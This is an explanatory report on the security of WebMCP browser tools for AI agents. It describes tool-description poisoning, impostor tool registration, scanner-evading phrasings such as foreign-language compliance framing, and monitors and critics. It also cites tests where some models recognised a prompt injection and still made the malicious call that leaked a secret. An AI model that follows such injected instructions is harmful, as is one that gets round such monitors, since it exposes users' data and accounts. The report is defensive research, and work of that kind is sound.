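Lee and colleagues ask the WebMCP group for two additions. The first is script provenance, a browser record of which script registered each tool. Page code cannot produce this record reliably, because another script on the same page can easily fake the results of JavaScript's own methods for identifying the current script. The browser would have to track where code came from as it prepares the code to run.

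They also want sites to declare which scripts they trust to offer tools. A browser can record that shop.example loaded an analytics script, but that doesn't mean the shop wants the script to offer tools to agents. The declaration would resemble the existing Content Security Policy, in which a site lists where its scripts and other content may come from.

These additions would need to work together. Suppose the shop's list includes `/js/tools.js` but not the analytics script. The browser can't apply the list unless it knows which script registered `order_status`. A record of which script registered each tool is of limited use without the list, because an agent wouldn't normally know which files the shop trusts. With both, the browser could reject the analytics script's version of `order_status`, even if that script tried to register it first, and leave the name free for the shop.

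Lee and colleagues did not test either addition. If the analytics script replaced a function that `/js/tools.js` uses to build its descriptions (monkey-patching), the shop's trusted file could register the attacker's text, and the browser's record would still correctly name the shop's file. A site would also need to keep its list short, because an entry for a large tag manager, a script that loads other scripts, could let in scripts from many companies. The list would not protect users from a dishonest shop, which would include its own dishonest script.

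### Watching a tool while it runs

A browser can also compare a tool's actions with its declaration. While a tool runs, Phalanx monitors outgoing network requests and changes to the page. If a tool marked read-only starts sending data, Phalanx turns the tool's label red and reports the violation alongside the tool's output. The agent can then avoid the tool or ask the user before calling it again.

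The monitor gives its warning after a tool has sent the data. If `order_status` sends order number 1182 to an advertiser, the monitor can protect the next order number but not that one. It is therefore more useful against a tool that an agent calls many times than against one that can steal a password or place an order in a single call.

Deciding what counts as a violation is also difficult. Lee and colleagues give the example of a read-only tool that makes a network request, but an honest `order_status` has to send a request to shop.example to find out where the parcel is. A monitor could allow requests to the shop and flag those to other companies, but it could not detect the shop's server passing the data on. Other scripts also change the page while a tool is running, and Lee and colleagues warn that the monitor may attribute those changes to the wrong tool.

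Blocking a request before it leaves is better than detecting it afterwards. A site can already use a Content Security Policy to limit where its page can send data, which helps an honest shop contain a hostile script. For MCP servers on a user's computer, Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic enforces similar limits through the operating system. Aun and colleagues found that its strongest configuration blocked every direct transfer to an unapproved address. However, none of the seven configurations they tested, with three trials each, stopped their text-recognition tool from hiding the salary sheet in a request to the approved service. Across 91 further malicious variants, a list of approved destinations stopped all 71 that contacted the attacker's own server and none of the 20 that used an approved one.

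Aun and colleagues instead control what the tool's code can read. Their system starts a fresh copy of the tool for each call, or several copies if the call involves destinations with different permissions. The copy that contacts the text-recognition service receives the invoice but never the salary sheet, so a hidden routine has no forbidden data to send there. They detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs, while the weaker defences they tested leaked data in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds.

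The approach requires someone to label the data and decide which destinations may receive it, and it does not stop a tool from sending a harmful command to an approved service. It also depends on controlling the computer where the tool runs. A browser could not start a fresh copy of shop.example's server for each call, so for the part of a website tool that runs on that server, the browser could protect only data that the agent has not yet sent.

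## Are tools more believable when they are tied to the visible page?

Signatures, reviews and monitors all try to make a separate description of an action trustworthy. Safari's WebKit project would rather have no separate description. It formally opposed WebMCP on 11 June 2026, arguing that agents should use the same controls as people. Sharing controls would remove some mismatches between a tool and the page. But even a tool built from a visible form has a description that the site wrote, and its effects still depend on a server the user cannot see.

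### WebKit's objection

*Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes Mike Wyrzykowski, who argued for the Safari team that if an agent has trouble using a site, the page's markup is missing something. He argued that this should be fixed in HTML and ARIA, a set of attributes that describe a control's type and state to screen readers, so that users, assistive technology and agents all benefit.

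A WebMCP tool describes an action that the visible page already describes. In a passage quoted on hidde.blog, WebKit argues that this won't make agents reliable, because the model still chooses a tool by its name and description, which can be ambiguous and which nobody can verify.

Two descriptions of the same action can also come to disagree without any dishonesty. Suppose shop.example starts charging for returns and adds the fee to its returns page, but forgets to update the description of its `return_item` tool, which still lists returns as free. An agent that calls the tool may then miss the fee that customers see on the page.

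Wyrzykowski's deeper concern is that sites could give agents a better interface and leave people who rely on a keyboard or screen reader with a worse one. Wyrzykowski sees an agent acting for a user as, in effect, assistive technology, which should operate a site as the user would. Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext*, an entry in a catalogue of browser features, lists eight areas of concern for WebKit, including duplication, privacy, security and the choice of standards group.

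### What a form can guarantee

WebMCP's declarative method comes closest to what WebKit wants, because it turns a form's own fields into the tool's inputs (Klepper and Beaufort, *Declarative API*, 2026). If shop.example adds a "maximum price" box to its search form, the tool gets a matching input. With the imperative method, a developer has to update the input schema separately and may forget.

*WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (2026), an essay on the dispute, argues that a form-based tool cannot drift from the page because it is the page. This is true of the form's fields, but the site still writes the tool's name and description as free text. In InfoQ's (2026) example, a developer labels a form "Search flights" and adds a sentence about what it does. The browser would accept the same label on a form that subscribes the user to a newsletter.

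| Part of the tool | Built from a form | Written in JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The browser takes them from the form | The developer lists them separately |
| Name and description | The developer writes them | The developer writes them |
| Code in the page | Submits the form, and can include other scripts | Can be any function |
| Effects on the server | Hidden from the user and the browser | Hidden from the user and the browser |
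| Equivalent for people | The form itself, if it is visible | Only if the site also provides a control |

The code behind a form can also be more complicated than the form suggests. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026) records a review by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which assesses how proposed features would affect the web as a whole. In a call with the group on 5 August, Dominic Farolino said that developers usually attach their own code to a form's submit event. That code can do anything an imperative tool can.

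A visible control can mislead people as well as agents. If a button is labeled "Track my order" but the shop's server cancels the order, tying the tool to the button protects neither the customer who clicks it nor the agent that submits the form.

Tying a tool to the visible page makes deception harder to keep up, because customers who lost their orders would complain. A site could lie in a tool description that only agents read, and no customer would notice the wording. An agent could also compare a form's description with its visible label and ask the user if the two differ. These protections are strongest on busy sites where most problems are mistakes. A fraudulent site can write a false label to match its false description, and may have few customers to warn others.

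A rule written in HTML can also apply to both people and agents. At a TAG meeting in September, Marcos Cáceres criticised a demonstration in which a developer had put the limits on an input in text for the model instead of using HTML's `min` and `max` attributes. A model might overlook a limit in a description, but a browser can check an HTML limit whoever fills in the field. A careful site would check it again on the server.

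### Tools that bypass the page

The essay mainly criticizes an example in the WebMCP specification, a tool called `addToCart` that contacts the shop's server directly, bypassing the page. If the visible "Add to cart" button doesn't work with a keyboard, the tool doesn't fix it, and the shop may be less likely to notice the fault because agents can still complete the task. The essay warns that sites could neglect the human interface once agents bring in enough business, as they did with separate "accessible versions" of websites.

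A tool that contacts the server directly is also harder for the user to check. If the shop displays a delivery warning when someone presses the button, the tool may skip it. The cart might update on the screen afterwards, but the user would have missed the warning.

Chromium's developers acknowledge that web developers may have to duplicate functions that already drive the page, but hope that most imperative tools will be "thin wrappers" around existing code. The essay would accept imperative tools if they were thin wrappers, but points out that nothing guarantees this. It proposes that each imperative tool should correspond to a real control that assistive technology can also reach.

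The browser could check that such a control exists but, according to the essay itself, not that it is easy to use. The rule also wouldn't prove that the tool and the control do the same thing, unless both had to run the same code. The rule would at least give users a control to compare the tool with.

After WebKit announced its opposition, the proposal's author at Google asked whether a version with only form-based tools would be acceptable, and if not, which changes to the imperative method would help. Both questions were still open in mid-June.

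### Why developers want more than forms

Proponents reply that many useful actions are not "form-shaped". Farolino's examples are filtering items on a page and adding an overlay in a picture editor. A form normally sends the user to another page, which suits neither task.

Yoav Weiss, who is deploying WebMCP at Shopify, compared demanding HTML alone to asking why the web needs JavaScript. Shopify's tools let agents browse collections, manage orders, switch between product variants and search store policies. Weiss argued that standard HTML elements for all these actions would take years to define and would still not cover what other kinds of sites need. He supports adding common actions to HTML later, alongside WebMCP.

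The accessibility essay accepts part of this argument. The accessibility tree, the structure a browser provides to screen readers, can represent an origin field, a date picker and a passenger counter, but not a whole task, such as booking a summer flight to Amsterdam for a parent with two infants.

Idan Levin, whose company nekuda runs a WebMCP benchmark, doubts that richer HTML would be a real alternative. If the markup only helps an agent understand the page, the agent still has to read, act, wait and read again. If the markup also describes actions with typed inputs, outputs and side effects, it has become another tool interface. The markup in Levin's second case would still differ from an imperative tool if each action stayed attached to a visible control, and that attachment is what matters for trust.

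Farolino (2026) also pointed to Apple, which makes Safari. Siri's AI features operate Mac apps only through App Intents, an interface much like imperative WebMCP, even though Mac apps are known for good accessibility. This is good evidence that accessible controls don't remove the demand for tools, but weaker evidence that website tools are safe to trust, because people at least choose which apps to install.

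### How often sites register each kind

Farolino reported that during Chrome's trial, developers had registered imperative tools about 172 million times and declarative tools about 20,000 times. These figures are in the web version of Farolino's 6 August comment but not in the copy emailed that day, so they must have been added later.

In the minutes of the previous day's call, Farolino instead reports "a couple million" declarative registrations, and the note-taker missed the other figure. Farolino's written number is probably more reliable than rough notes of a conversation. With either number, imperative registrations far outnumber declarative ones, by about 8,600 to one using the written figure and about 86 to one if the declarative total was two million.

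These figures count registrations, not developers or calls by agents. One platform can have a large effect on them. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* reports that Shopify put ten tools on every Liquid storefront. If every page view on those storefronts registered all ten, 17.2 million views would produce 172 million registrations. Farolino gave no breakdown by site.

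Andrew Nolan, who helped write the original proposal, said on the August call that developers only ever mention the imperative method. That supports Farolino's claim about what developers prefer. But Cáceres objected that JavaScript developers will use a JavaScript interface if someone gives them one, so their preference doesn't show that the design is better for users.

### What direct calls save

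The most detailed cost figures come from nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (20 August 2026). The company gave agents 49 tasks on eight sites and compared those using WebMCP with those working from screenshots, the page's structure or both. Over 2,352 runs, the WebMCP agents succeeded in 97% of attempts, compared with 84% to 94% for the other interfaces. They were also 3 to 11 times cheaper and 3 to 4 times faster.

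The table counts each combination of a task and a method as solved if most attempts succeeded.

| Type of task | Solved with WebMCP | Solved without WebMCP | Cost without WebMCP, relative to WebMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an answer (1–2 steps) | 105 of 105 | 92 of 105 | 6.0 times |
| Short action (3–5 steps) | 80 of 80 | 75 of 80 | 7.8 times |
| Long action (6–10 steps) | 40 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 10.4 times |
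| Transaction (8–15 steps) | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 11.7 times |

The savings grow with the length of the task because an agent without tools keeps rereading the page, while a tool returns a short result. But WebMCP did not help agents complete transactions. All 21 attempts to buy a T-shirt as a guest with WebMCP failed, whereas 14 of the 27 attempts without it succeeded. Since every model failed with the tools, the shop's tools may not have covered a necessary step. An agent that can also use the visible page has a way to continue when this happens.

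Nekuda has a commercial interest in WebMCP, though it published the raw results. Research on related interfaces is mixed. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, a University of Mannheim study that used older models such as GPT-5, found that agents using MCP or one of two other direct interfaces completed about 11 percentage points more search tasks than agents reading HTML. They also used two to five times fewer tokens, the units of text that determine much of a model's cost.

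*The Tool Illusion* (2026), however, found that giving tools to three web agents on WebArena, a set of test websites, generally increased their token use, most of all for an agent with a very large tool library. Only one agent needed fewer steps, and it had just a few fairly simple tools per site. Some of the tools were written by language models and were of little use, so the result may not apply to a shop with a small, well-made set.

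None of these comparisons measures whether an agent can detect a false description. Levin argued that direct calls have a security benefit because an agent that reads less of a page also reads less text that might contain a prompt injection. This is plausible if the agent uses the tools instead of reading the page. If it does both, the tool descriptions give an attacker one more place to put instructions.

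### Can a web interface make an agent safe?

On the August call, Farolino argued that most of the security concerns about WebMCP are really about AI agents. A careless agent could type a social security number into a pizza shop's ordinary form, or take personal details from a user's email and enter them on the wrong site. No web interface could prevent this, because the agent controls what it reads and sends. If browser makers abandoned WebMCP, the same problems would remain, so Farolino wanted them solved in another layer of the system.

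Matthew Atkinson, one of the TAG's reviewers, accepted that agents already create these risks. But Atkinson said that building WebMCP into browsers would make agents part of the web platform, and that a new feature should improve on the current situation. Standardising WebMCP would make things worse if its security and privacy problems were still unsolved.

Sarah Drasner, another supporter of WebMCP, wanted the group to compare what happens with and without it. She argued that agents already read pages and encounter prompt injection, and that waiting for a complete solution would not stop them. Lola Odelola of the TAG replied that an industry practice should not become a standard just because it exists, and that users' safety comes before the convenience of site authors.

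Farolino is right that changes to WebMCP alone cannot stop an agent from sending data to the wrong site. But WebMCP does create some of the risks. A hostile script can take the name `order_status` before the shop does. This is possible only because the browser keeps a list of named tools, and changes to that list could prevent it. The specification should address such problems even if the agent's maker has to solve the others.

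Atkinson's claim is harder to test. WebMCP would increase the overall risk if it led many more people to let agents act in their accounts, but could reduce it if it replaced error-prone clicking with well-designed tools. Nobody on the call had measurements of both effects. The benchmarks show that tools make agents cheaper and faster, which is some reason to expect more use.

### Where Mozilla stands

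Mozilla has been more open to WebMCP than WebKit. In mid-June one of its reviewers proposed a neutral position, to be revisited once there was evidence of how sites used the feature. The reviewer left open whether WebMCP worsens mismatches between a tool and its page, or whether these are unavoidable when language models operate a browser. At a meeting on 25 June, according to W3C, Mozilla's Benjamin VanderSloot thought it made sense for the work to advance beyond the community group.

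By August, Farolino, a WebMCP proponent, reported that Mozilla agreed on the need for something beyond HTML and supported the imperative method, with some changes. On 9 October, Farolino said that the WebMCP developers were still making changes to gain Mozilla's support, and asked the TAG to wait for Mozilla's updated position.

### The Architecture Group's review

Cáceres, who had contributed to WebKit's position, opened the TAG's review on 11 June, the day WebKit announced its opposition. Cáceres told the group that WebMCP might affect web architecture more than anything Cáceres had seen. Another reviewer, Christian Liebel, liked the proposal because it resembled the way developers give tools to AI models elsewhere.

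The disagreement was still unresolved on 21 September. Liebel recommended publishing the arguments on each side and stating that there was no consensus. One member suggested starting with the imperative method and later adding the most successful actions to HTML. Atkinson noted that W3C's accessibility group had asked for the opposite order. Luke Warlow suggested basing imperative tools on HTML, so that screen reader users would not get something different from what other people see.

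In October the members discussed labels such as "proceed with caution" and "concerns — non blocking". Some worried that developers would read "satisfied with concerns" as approval and ignore the concerns, which had happened with an earlier review.

According to W3C TAG, Liebel posted the group's interim view on 26 October. The group accepted that agents can be slow, unreliable and expensive when they operate pages, and that WebMCP addresses these problems. But it was concerned that sites might offer functions that people and screen readers cannot reach, and that users might have to ask an agent which tools exist. Some members wanted the declarative method fully worked out before browsers released the imperative one.

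Liebel also pointed out that success still depends on the model and the wording of the description. A small model might not understand the language a site uses for its tools. In form-based tools, each element can have its own language label, but imperative tools have only the page's language setting. The group questioned the name WebMCP because the proposal covers only registering tools, and suggested "Tools" instead.

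The TAG had published no final resolution by 24 November. It plans a separate document on agentic browsing, covering security, privacy and how users delegate their identity to agents. The plan partly follows Farolino's division between the agent and the web interface. However, the TAG considers those concerns relevant to WebMCP too and wants its own list addressed before the feature ships.

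## How well can a model detect a false or malicious tool description?

A site writes the descriptions of its own tools, whether it builds them from forms or from JavaScript. A model could protect the user by detecting an instruction hidden in the metadata, such as a sentence in the `order_status` description telling the agent to forward the user's emails. It could also detect that an ordinary description is false, for example when the description says `order_status` returns a delivery date but the shop's server cancels the order.

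The best current models resist most hidden instructions. They are much less likely to detect a description that is simply false, because it can have exactly the same wording as a true one.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands separately from the data they apply to, so that text a customer types cannot run as a command. A language model, however, processes instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens, and Chrome for Developers concludes that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model.

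In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that the obvious fixes create new vulnerabilities. Attackers can copy a delimiter, and if the model gives some instructions priority over others, they can claim that priority for their own. Adding a second model to check the first gives attackers another model to fool.

Tool descriptions pose an extra difficulty because honest ones contain instructions too. An honest shop might tell agents to call `get_cart` before `update_cart`, since `update_cart` removes any line the agent leaves out. The framing attacks in Lee and colleagues' study took the same form. A model would misuse honest tools if it ignored every instruction in metadata, so it has to judge whether each one serves the user's task.

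Some manipulative descriptions contain no command. *MCP-38* includes wording that presents a tool as "preferred" or as "more secure" than the alternatives. An honest publisher could write the same about a tool that really is more secure, so a model can't tell from the wording alone whether the description is honest.

According to *MCP-ITP* (2026), injections that work in a tool's results mostly fail when the attacker moves them into the tool's description. *MCP-ITP* therefore automates a different attack, in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool. Instead, the poisoned tool's description leads the agent to misuse a legitimate tool, so a user who checked the list of calls would see only familiar names. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a success rate of 84.2% for this method.

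### True and false descriptions with the same wording

Suppose two shops each offer an `order_status` tool with identical metadata. One shop's server only reports the delivery date, while the other's also sells the customer's order history. Any check based only on the metadata must give the same result for both tools, so it will be wrong about one of them. A more capable model has the same problem, because the metadata doesn't show what each server does with the customer's data.

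A model can catch clumsy lies by comparing a tool's description with other evidence. If `order_status` takes a card number as input, that input doesn't fit the tool's stated purpose. The site's reputation or an odd result may also reveal a false description, though the model sees the result only after the call has taken effect.

Classifiers trained on examples have the same limit. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) reports that trained models detected malicious MCP tool descriptions much better than existing rule-based methods. The study found no features that definitively mark a description as malicious, and the models relied on the wording in context. This approach depends on malicious descriptions reading differently from honest ones, but an attacker can copy an honest description word for word.

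*TRUSTDESC* (2026) replaces the publisher's description with one generated from the tool's code, so a poisoned description never reaches the agent. The system works out which parts of the code can run, generates a description from those parts, and then runs the tool to check the description.

A browser could try this with website tools, since it has the page's code. The new description would show that a function contacted an advertiser, but not what happened on the shop's server.

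### Eighteen models and twelve frameworks

The broadest recent test of hidden instructions is Shaikh and Montaruli's study of MCP tool poisoning, presented in November 2026. The study tested 18 models on 45 attack scenarios in 12 configurations, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Eleven configurations used agent frameworks, which are software libraries that developers use to connect a model to tools, and the twelfth used a direct connection through OpenAI's programming interface.

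In each run, the agent had an ordinary task and access to two MCP servers. One was legitimate and offered five tools for handling files and sending web requests. The other belonged to the attacker, who controlled its tools' metadata and results. The researchers planted a file containing a secret in the agent's workspace and ran a separate server to simulate the attacker's address.

They counted an attack as successful if the agent made a call that targeted this address or contained the secret, if it read the planted file as instructed, or if the address received a request. By this measure, 2,113 of the 9,215 runs with a verdict succeeded, or 22.9%. The evidence of harm varied:

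- In 255 runs, the attacker's address received the secret.
- In 487 runs, it received a request without the secret.
- In 1,371 runs, the agent made a malicious call but the address received nothing.

Theft was confirmed in about 2.8% of all runs with a verdict. That figure probably understates the danger. In 1,067 of the runs without a request, the agent had called a tool on the malicious server that only recorded the call, and a real attacker could have kept whatever the agent sent.

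The success rate depended heavily on the model. The table shows half of the 18.

| Model | Successful attacks | Runs with a verdict | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
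| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Newer models were not always safer. Anthropic's models improved with each generation, but Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli suspect that the work each company puts into resisting such attacks matters more than a model's size or age.

The frameworks made much less difference. Nine of the 12 configurations had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. One of the nine was the direct connection, which uses no framework, at 25.3%. This is good evidence that the other eight added no protection overall. Individual models varied more across those nine configurations. The median gap between a model's highest and lowest rates was 10.2 percentage points, and the gap reached 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick.

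The three outliers' results came from design choices made for other reasons. Pydantic AI (16.6%) doesn't allow two tools to have the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios that reused a legitimate tool's name. WebMCP has a similar rule within a page, but an impostor can benefit from it by registering first. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing request, although the model still issued it. Smolagents (34.4%) presents tools to the model as Python code, which seems to make injected instructions more effective.

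Models did not always detect the attacks they resisted. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description, but Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 17 of the 453 runs in which it resisted. In the rest, it may have just carried on with the user's task. In four of the ten successful attacks on Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the malicious call anyway. Developers of agent software therefore can't assume that a model will stop when it recognises an attack.

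A low attack success rate can also overstate a model's safety. The researchers did not measure how well each model completed the tasks without an attack, so a model might look safe because it is poor at using tools. The scenarios came from published techniques, and some models may have been trained on similar ones. The provider's content filter blocked dozens of Fable 5's runs before the model replied, and the researchers excluded them. Blocked runs leak nothing, but counting them all as successful attacks would raise Fable 5's rate to 13.5%.

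The results are for MCP servers in July 2026, not websites. But tool descriptions reach the model in much the same way with WebMCP, because the agent also places descriptions written by someone else in the model's context.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of their findings to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's developers replied that their library should pass on a server's information exactly as given. The maintainers of MCP's software kit wanted the application running the agent to review tool calls. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework already describes MCP servers as trusted. That assumption would not suit a browser, which has to open pages from sites nobody has vetted.

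### Why a scanner missed 25 of 45 attacks

Shaikh and Montaruli also built a scanner to test the effect of checking descriptions before the model reads them. It searched for instruction patterns (such as a command followed by a tool name or web address), encoded text, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. They ran it on the attack scenarios and on 125 honest descriptions from ten public MCP servers.

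| Check | Attack scenarios flagged | Honest descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction patterns | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| Over 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 | 9 of 125 |

In some of the 25 missed attacks, the attackers put their instructions in tool results or elsewhere outside the description, where the scanner didn't check. In others, they phrased the instruction as a policy, wrote it in another language, built it around a file path or hid it in invisible characters. The check for encoded text failed because the attackers used a simple letter substitution and the scanner searched for other encodings.

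Some of these evasions also worked well on the models. Instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance requirement succeeded in 66.0% of runs, which suggests that the models' safety training is weaker outside English. Invisible characters got past the scanner but failed against the models in all 209 runs.

Six of the nine honest descriptions that the scanner flagged mentioned another tool for a good reason, such as to recommend a different one for text files. If 1% of tools were malicious, as in the earlier invented example, a scanner with the same error rates would flag about 44 of the 100 malicious tools in a collection of 10,000, along with about 713 of the 9,900 honest ones. Roughly 94% of its warnings would be false, so a browser that blocked every flagged tool would break many honest sites.

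### Results from recent system cards

AI companies publish their own injection tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, uses a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks that people devised in public competitions, across 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen.

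An attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of single attempts and had a 1.0% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. The 15-attempt figure was 4.1% when the model operated a computer through its screen and 0.0% when it used tools. For the strongest model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, it was 9.2%, and for most others it was between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's general safety filters but no protection specific to prompt injection.

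Such figures depend heavily on the attacks in the test. In July, Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the card quoted in Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Opus 5's rate rose to 4.8% in the September card, probably mostly because Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report.

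The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser-use scenarios. Only that spring, attacks on a browser agent running Opus 4.8 had succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*. However, the September card's browser test used attacks developed against the older Opus 4.7, so newer models did not face an attacker who had studied them.

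Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Its coding tests instead used an automated attacker that had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models and made 200 attempts at each scenario. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 31 scenarios. Adding probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions lowered the success rate to 2.05% and the number of scenarios with a success to 18. Against Sonnet 5, a smaller model, only 0.3% of attempts succeeded even without probes.

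Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact system they face, and that repeated attempts raise the chance of getting caught. Both obstacles are smaller for a dishonest website, which can open its own page in a public browser agent and revise a tool's description until the attack works, without approaching any victims. It can then show that description to every visitor who uses the same agent.

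OpenAI's results from August follow a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks in which the user tried to override its instructions, but on 3.77% of those hidden in material from tools, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to generate the attacks, so the percentages don't estimate how often real users suffer a breach. Google published no injection benchmark with the model that VentureBeat compared in the spring. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since these tests.

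These numbers measure whether a model follows an injected instruction, so they understate the difficulty of website tools. A model with a perfect score could still rely on a false description of what `order_status` does if the description contained no such instruction.

### Classifiers and length limits

No model resists every attack, so developers add other checks. One is a prompt injection classifier, a separate model trained to recognise attackers' instructions. Chrome for Developers advises agent builders to use it to scan the page and the tool descriptions before the agent calls any tool, and then to scan each result. If the classifier finds an injection in a result, the agent should receive an error instead of the text.

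Chrome's own agent has a classifier that checks every page the agent visits, according to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). The classifier runs at the same time as the model that plans the agent's actions, and blocks actions based on content it classifies as a deliberate attack. Parker, a member of Chrome's security team, acknowledges that the classifier cannot flag all malicious content that might influence the model.

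The reduction from 9.26% to 2.05% in Anthropic's coding tests shows how much such a check can help. But an attacker can adapt to both the classifier and the main model, as happened with the inspecting model in WebMCP-Phalanx. A classifier that looks for instructions also can't detect a false description that contains none.

Chrome for Developers recommends a simpler defense, in which an agent rejects any tool response above a set number of tokens. Long responses give an attacker more room, and a model close to its context limit may lose information or reason less well. Some attacks rely on length, such as burying an instruction in a long text, which succeeded in 24.2% of runs in Shaikh and Montaruli's study.

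However, an attacker loses little by being brief. A 500-character limit would have stopped the 1,203-word descriptions in Lee and colleagues' study, but the study's ordinary misleading descriptions succeeded more often than those did. A strict limit also hurts honest sites. An order-history tool may return a very long reply for a customer with ten years of orders, and a shop needs some space to explain that `update_cart` deletes unlisted items.

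### The User Alignment Critic

A critic is a model that checks a planned action before the agent carries it out. The main model in Chrome's agent has to read web pages, so an attacker can try to mislead it. Google therefore added a second model, the User Alignment Critic. According to Parker, it receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. If the critic judges that the action doesn't serve the user's goal, it vetoes the action and gives the main model feedback for a new plan. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user.

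Suppose a user asks where order 1182 is, and a product review leads the main model to plan a call to `change_delivery_address`. The critic compares the planned call with the user's question and rejects the call because changing the address doesn't help locate a parcel. The great advantage of this design is that the critic never reads the review, so the review's persuasive wording doesn't affect its decision. Parker gives no figures for how often the critic stops an attack or blocks a legitimate action.

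The design is less secure for website tools than for clicks and typing. Chrome for Developers suggests that a critic for WebMCP compare the user's prompt with the tool's function name and the arguments the agent plans to send. But the site chooses the function name. If `order_status` secretly cancels orders, a user's question about an order will still match a call to `order_status` with the right order number, so the critic has no grounds to reject it. The critic doesn't use the publisher's description, but it still relies on the publisher to name the tool accurately.

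A tool's name also leaves a small opening for injection. The same guidance lists tool names among the places where a site may hide instructions, so a critic that reads them is not fully isolated from untrusted text. WebMCP's limits on a name's length and characters reduce this risk. In one scenario in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, a tool's name contained a line break and a hidden comment, and the model's provider or the framework rejected it as invalid in eight of the 12 configurations. A deceptive name made of ordinary words, such as `verify_order_first`, would pass those rules.

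The critic's lack of context can also cause problems for honest sites. If a user wants to review a cart and the main model plans to call `finalizeCart`, the critic can't read the shop's explanation that this tool places the order. Showing it the description would help when the shop is honest, but would also let a dishonest shop address the critic directly. A developer could instead give the critic facts that the site did not write, such as the tool's origin as reported by the browser. Google does something similar for whole sites with Agent Origin Sets, which limit the origins an agent may interact with during a task.

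A critic can judge a tool call's inputs better than the tool's name, because the inputs are the actual data the agent is about to send. Chrome for Developers recommends that critics allow personal information only when a tool strictly needs it. In Huang's dress search, a critic could notice that the call included the user's age and location and stop it, whatever the site had named the tool. The critic would still need to know roughly what the search requires, since a location might be necessary to find dresses in nearby shops. A call with harmless inputs can also still do harm, because the tool runs in the user's signed-in session.

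## What should the user be asked to approve?

When software cannot tell whether a tool call serves the user, the agent can ask the user. If a customer of shop.example approves a request to place an order, that is good evidence that the customer wants the order, but no evidence that the shop's tool will place that order, charge the right amount and do nothing else, because the customer hasn't seen the tool's code either.

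A confirmation is therefore most useful for catching an agent's mistakes. In the `finalizeCart` example, a user who only wanted to review the cart would probably refuse a prompt that mentioned a purchase. A confirmation is less effective against a dishonest site, because the prompt may use the site's own description of the action.

### Whose words are in the dialogue?

The browser may display a tool's publisher-written title in its own interface. Users have reason to trust that interface more than a web page, since sites can't normally write there. In December 2025, the WebMCP group discussed how malicious sites could exploit text they control if it appeared there, according to W3C's minutes.

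Suppose a dishonest shop.example has a tool that buys a £12 delivery upgrade, and gives it the title "Confirm delivery slot". A dialogue built from the tool's metadata might look like this:

```text
Confirm delivery slot
Keeps the delivery time you chose for order 1182.
[Allow]   [Cancel]
```

A customer waiting for the order would probably allow it. The browser could instead build the dialogue from facts it knows:

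```text
Run a tool from https://shop.example in your signed-in account?
The agent will send: order number 1182, your phone number
Payment: £12.00 to shop.example, card ending 4821
The site's name for this tool: "Confirm delivery slot"
[Allow]   [Cancel]
```

The browser knows the origin and the exact inputs. The dialogue still shows the site's title to help the user tell tools apart, but attributes it to the site. The £12 charge gives the customer a reason to refuse, even though the shop never mentioned a charge.

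The browser can include the payment line only if it handles the payment. If the shop's server charges a card it has on file, the browser doesn't know the amount, and any figure in the dialogue is the shop's claim. The list of data is also incomplete, since it covers what the agent sends but not what the page's own code can already read. And if `order_status` secretly cancels orders, a dialogue showing the correct origin and order number would not warn the customer.

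MCP has similar rules for servers that request information from the user. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires the client to make clear which server is requesting the information and to let the user edit the answers to a form before sending them. If the server sends a link for the user to open, the client must show the link's host and get the user's consent before opening it.

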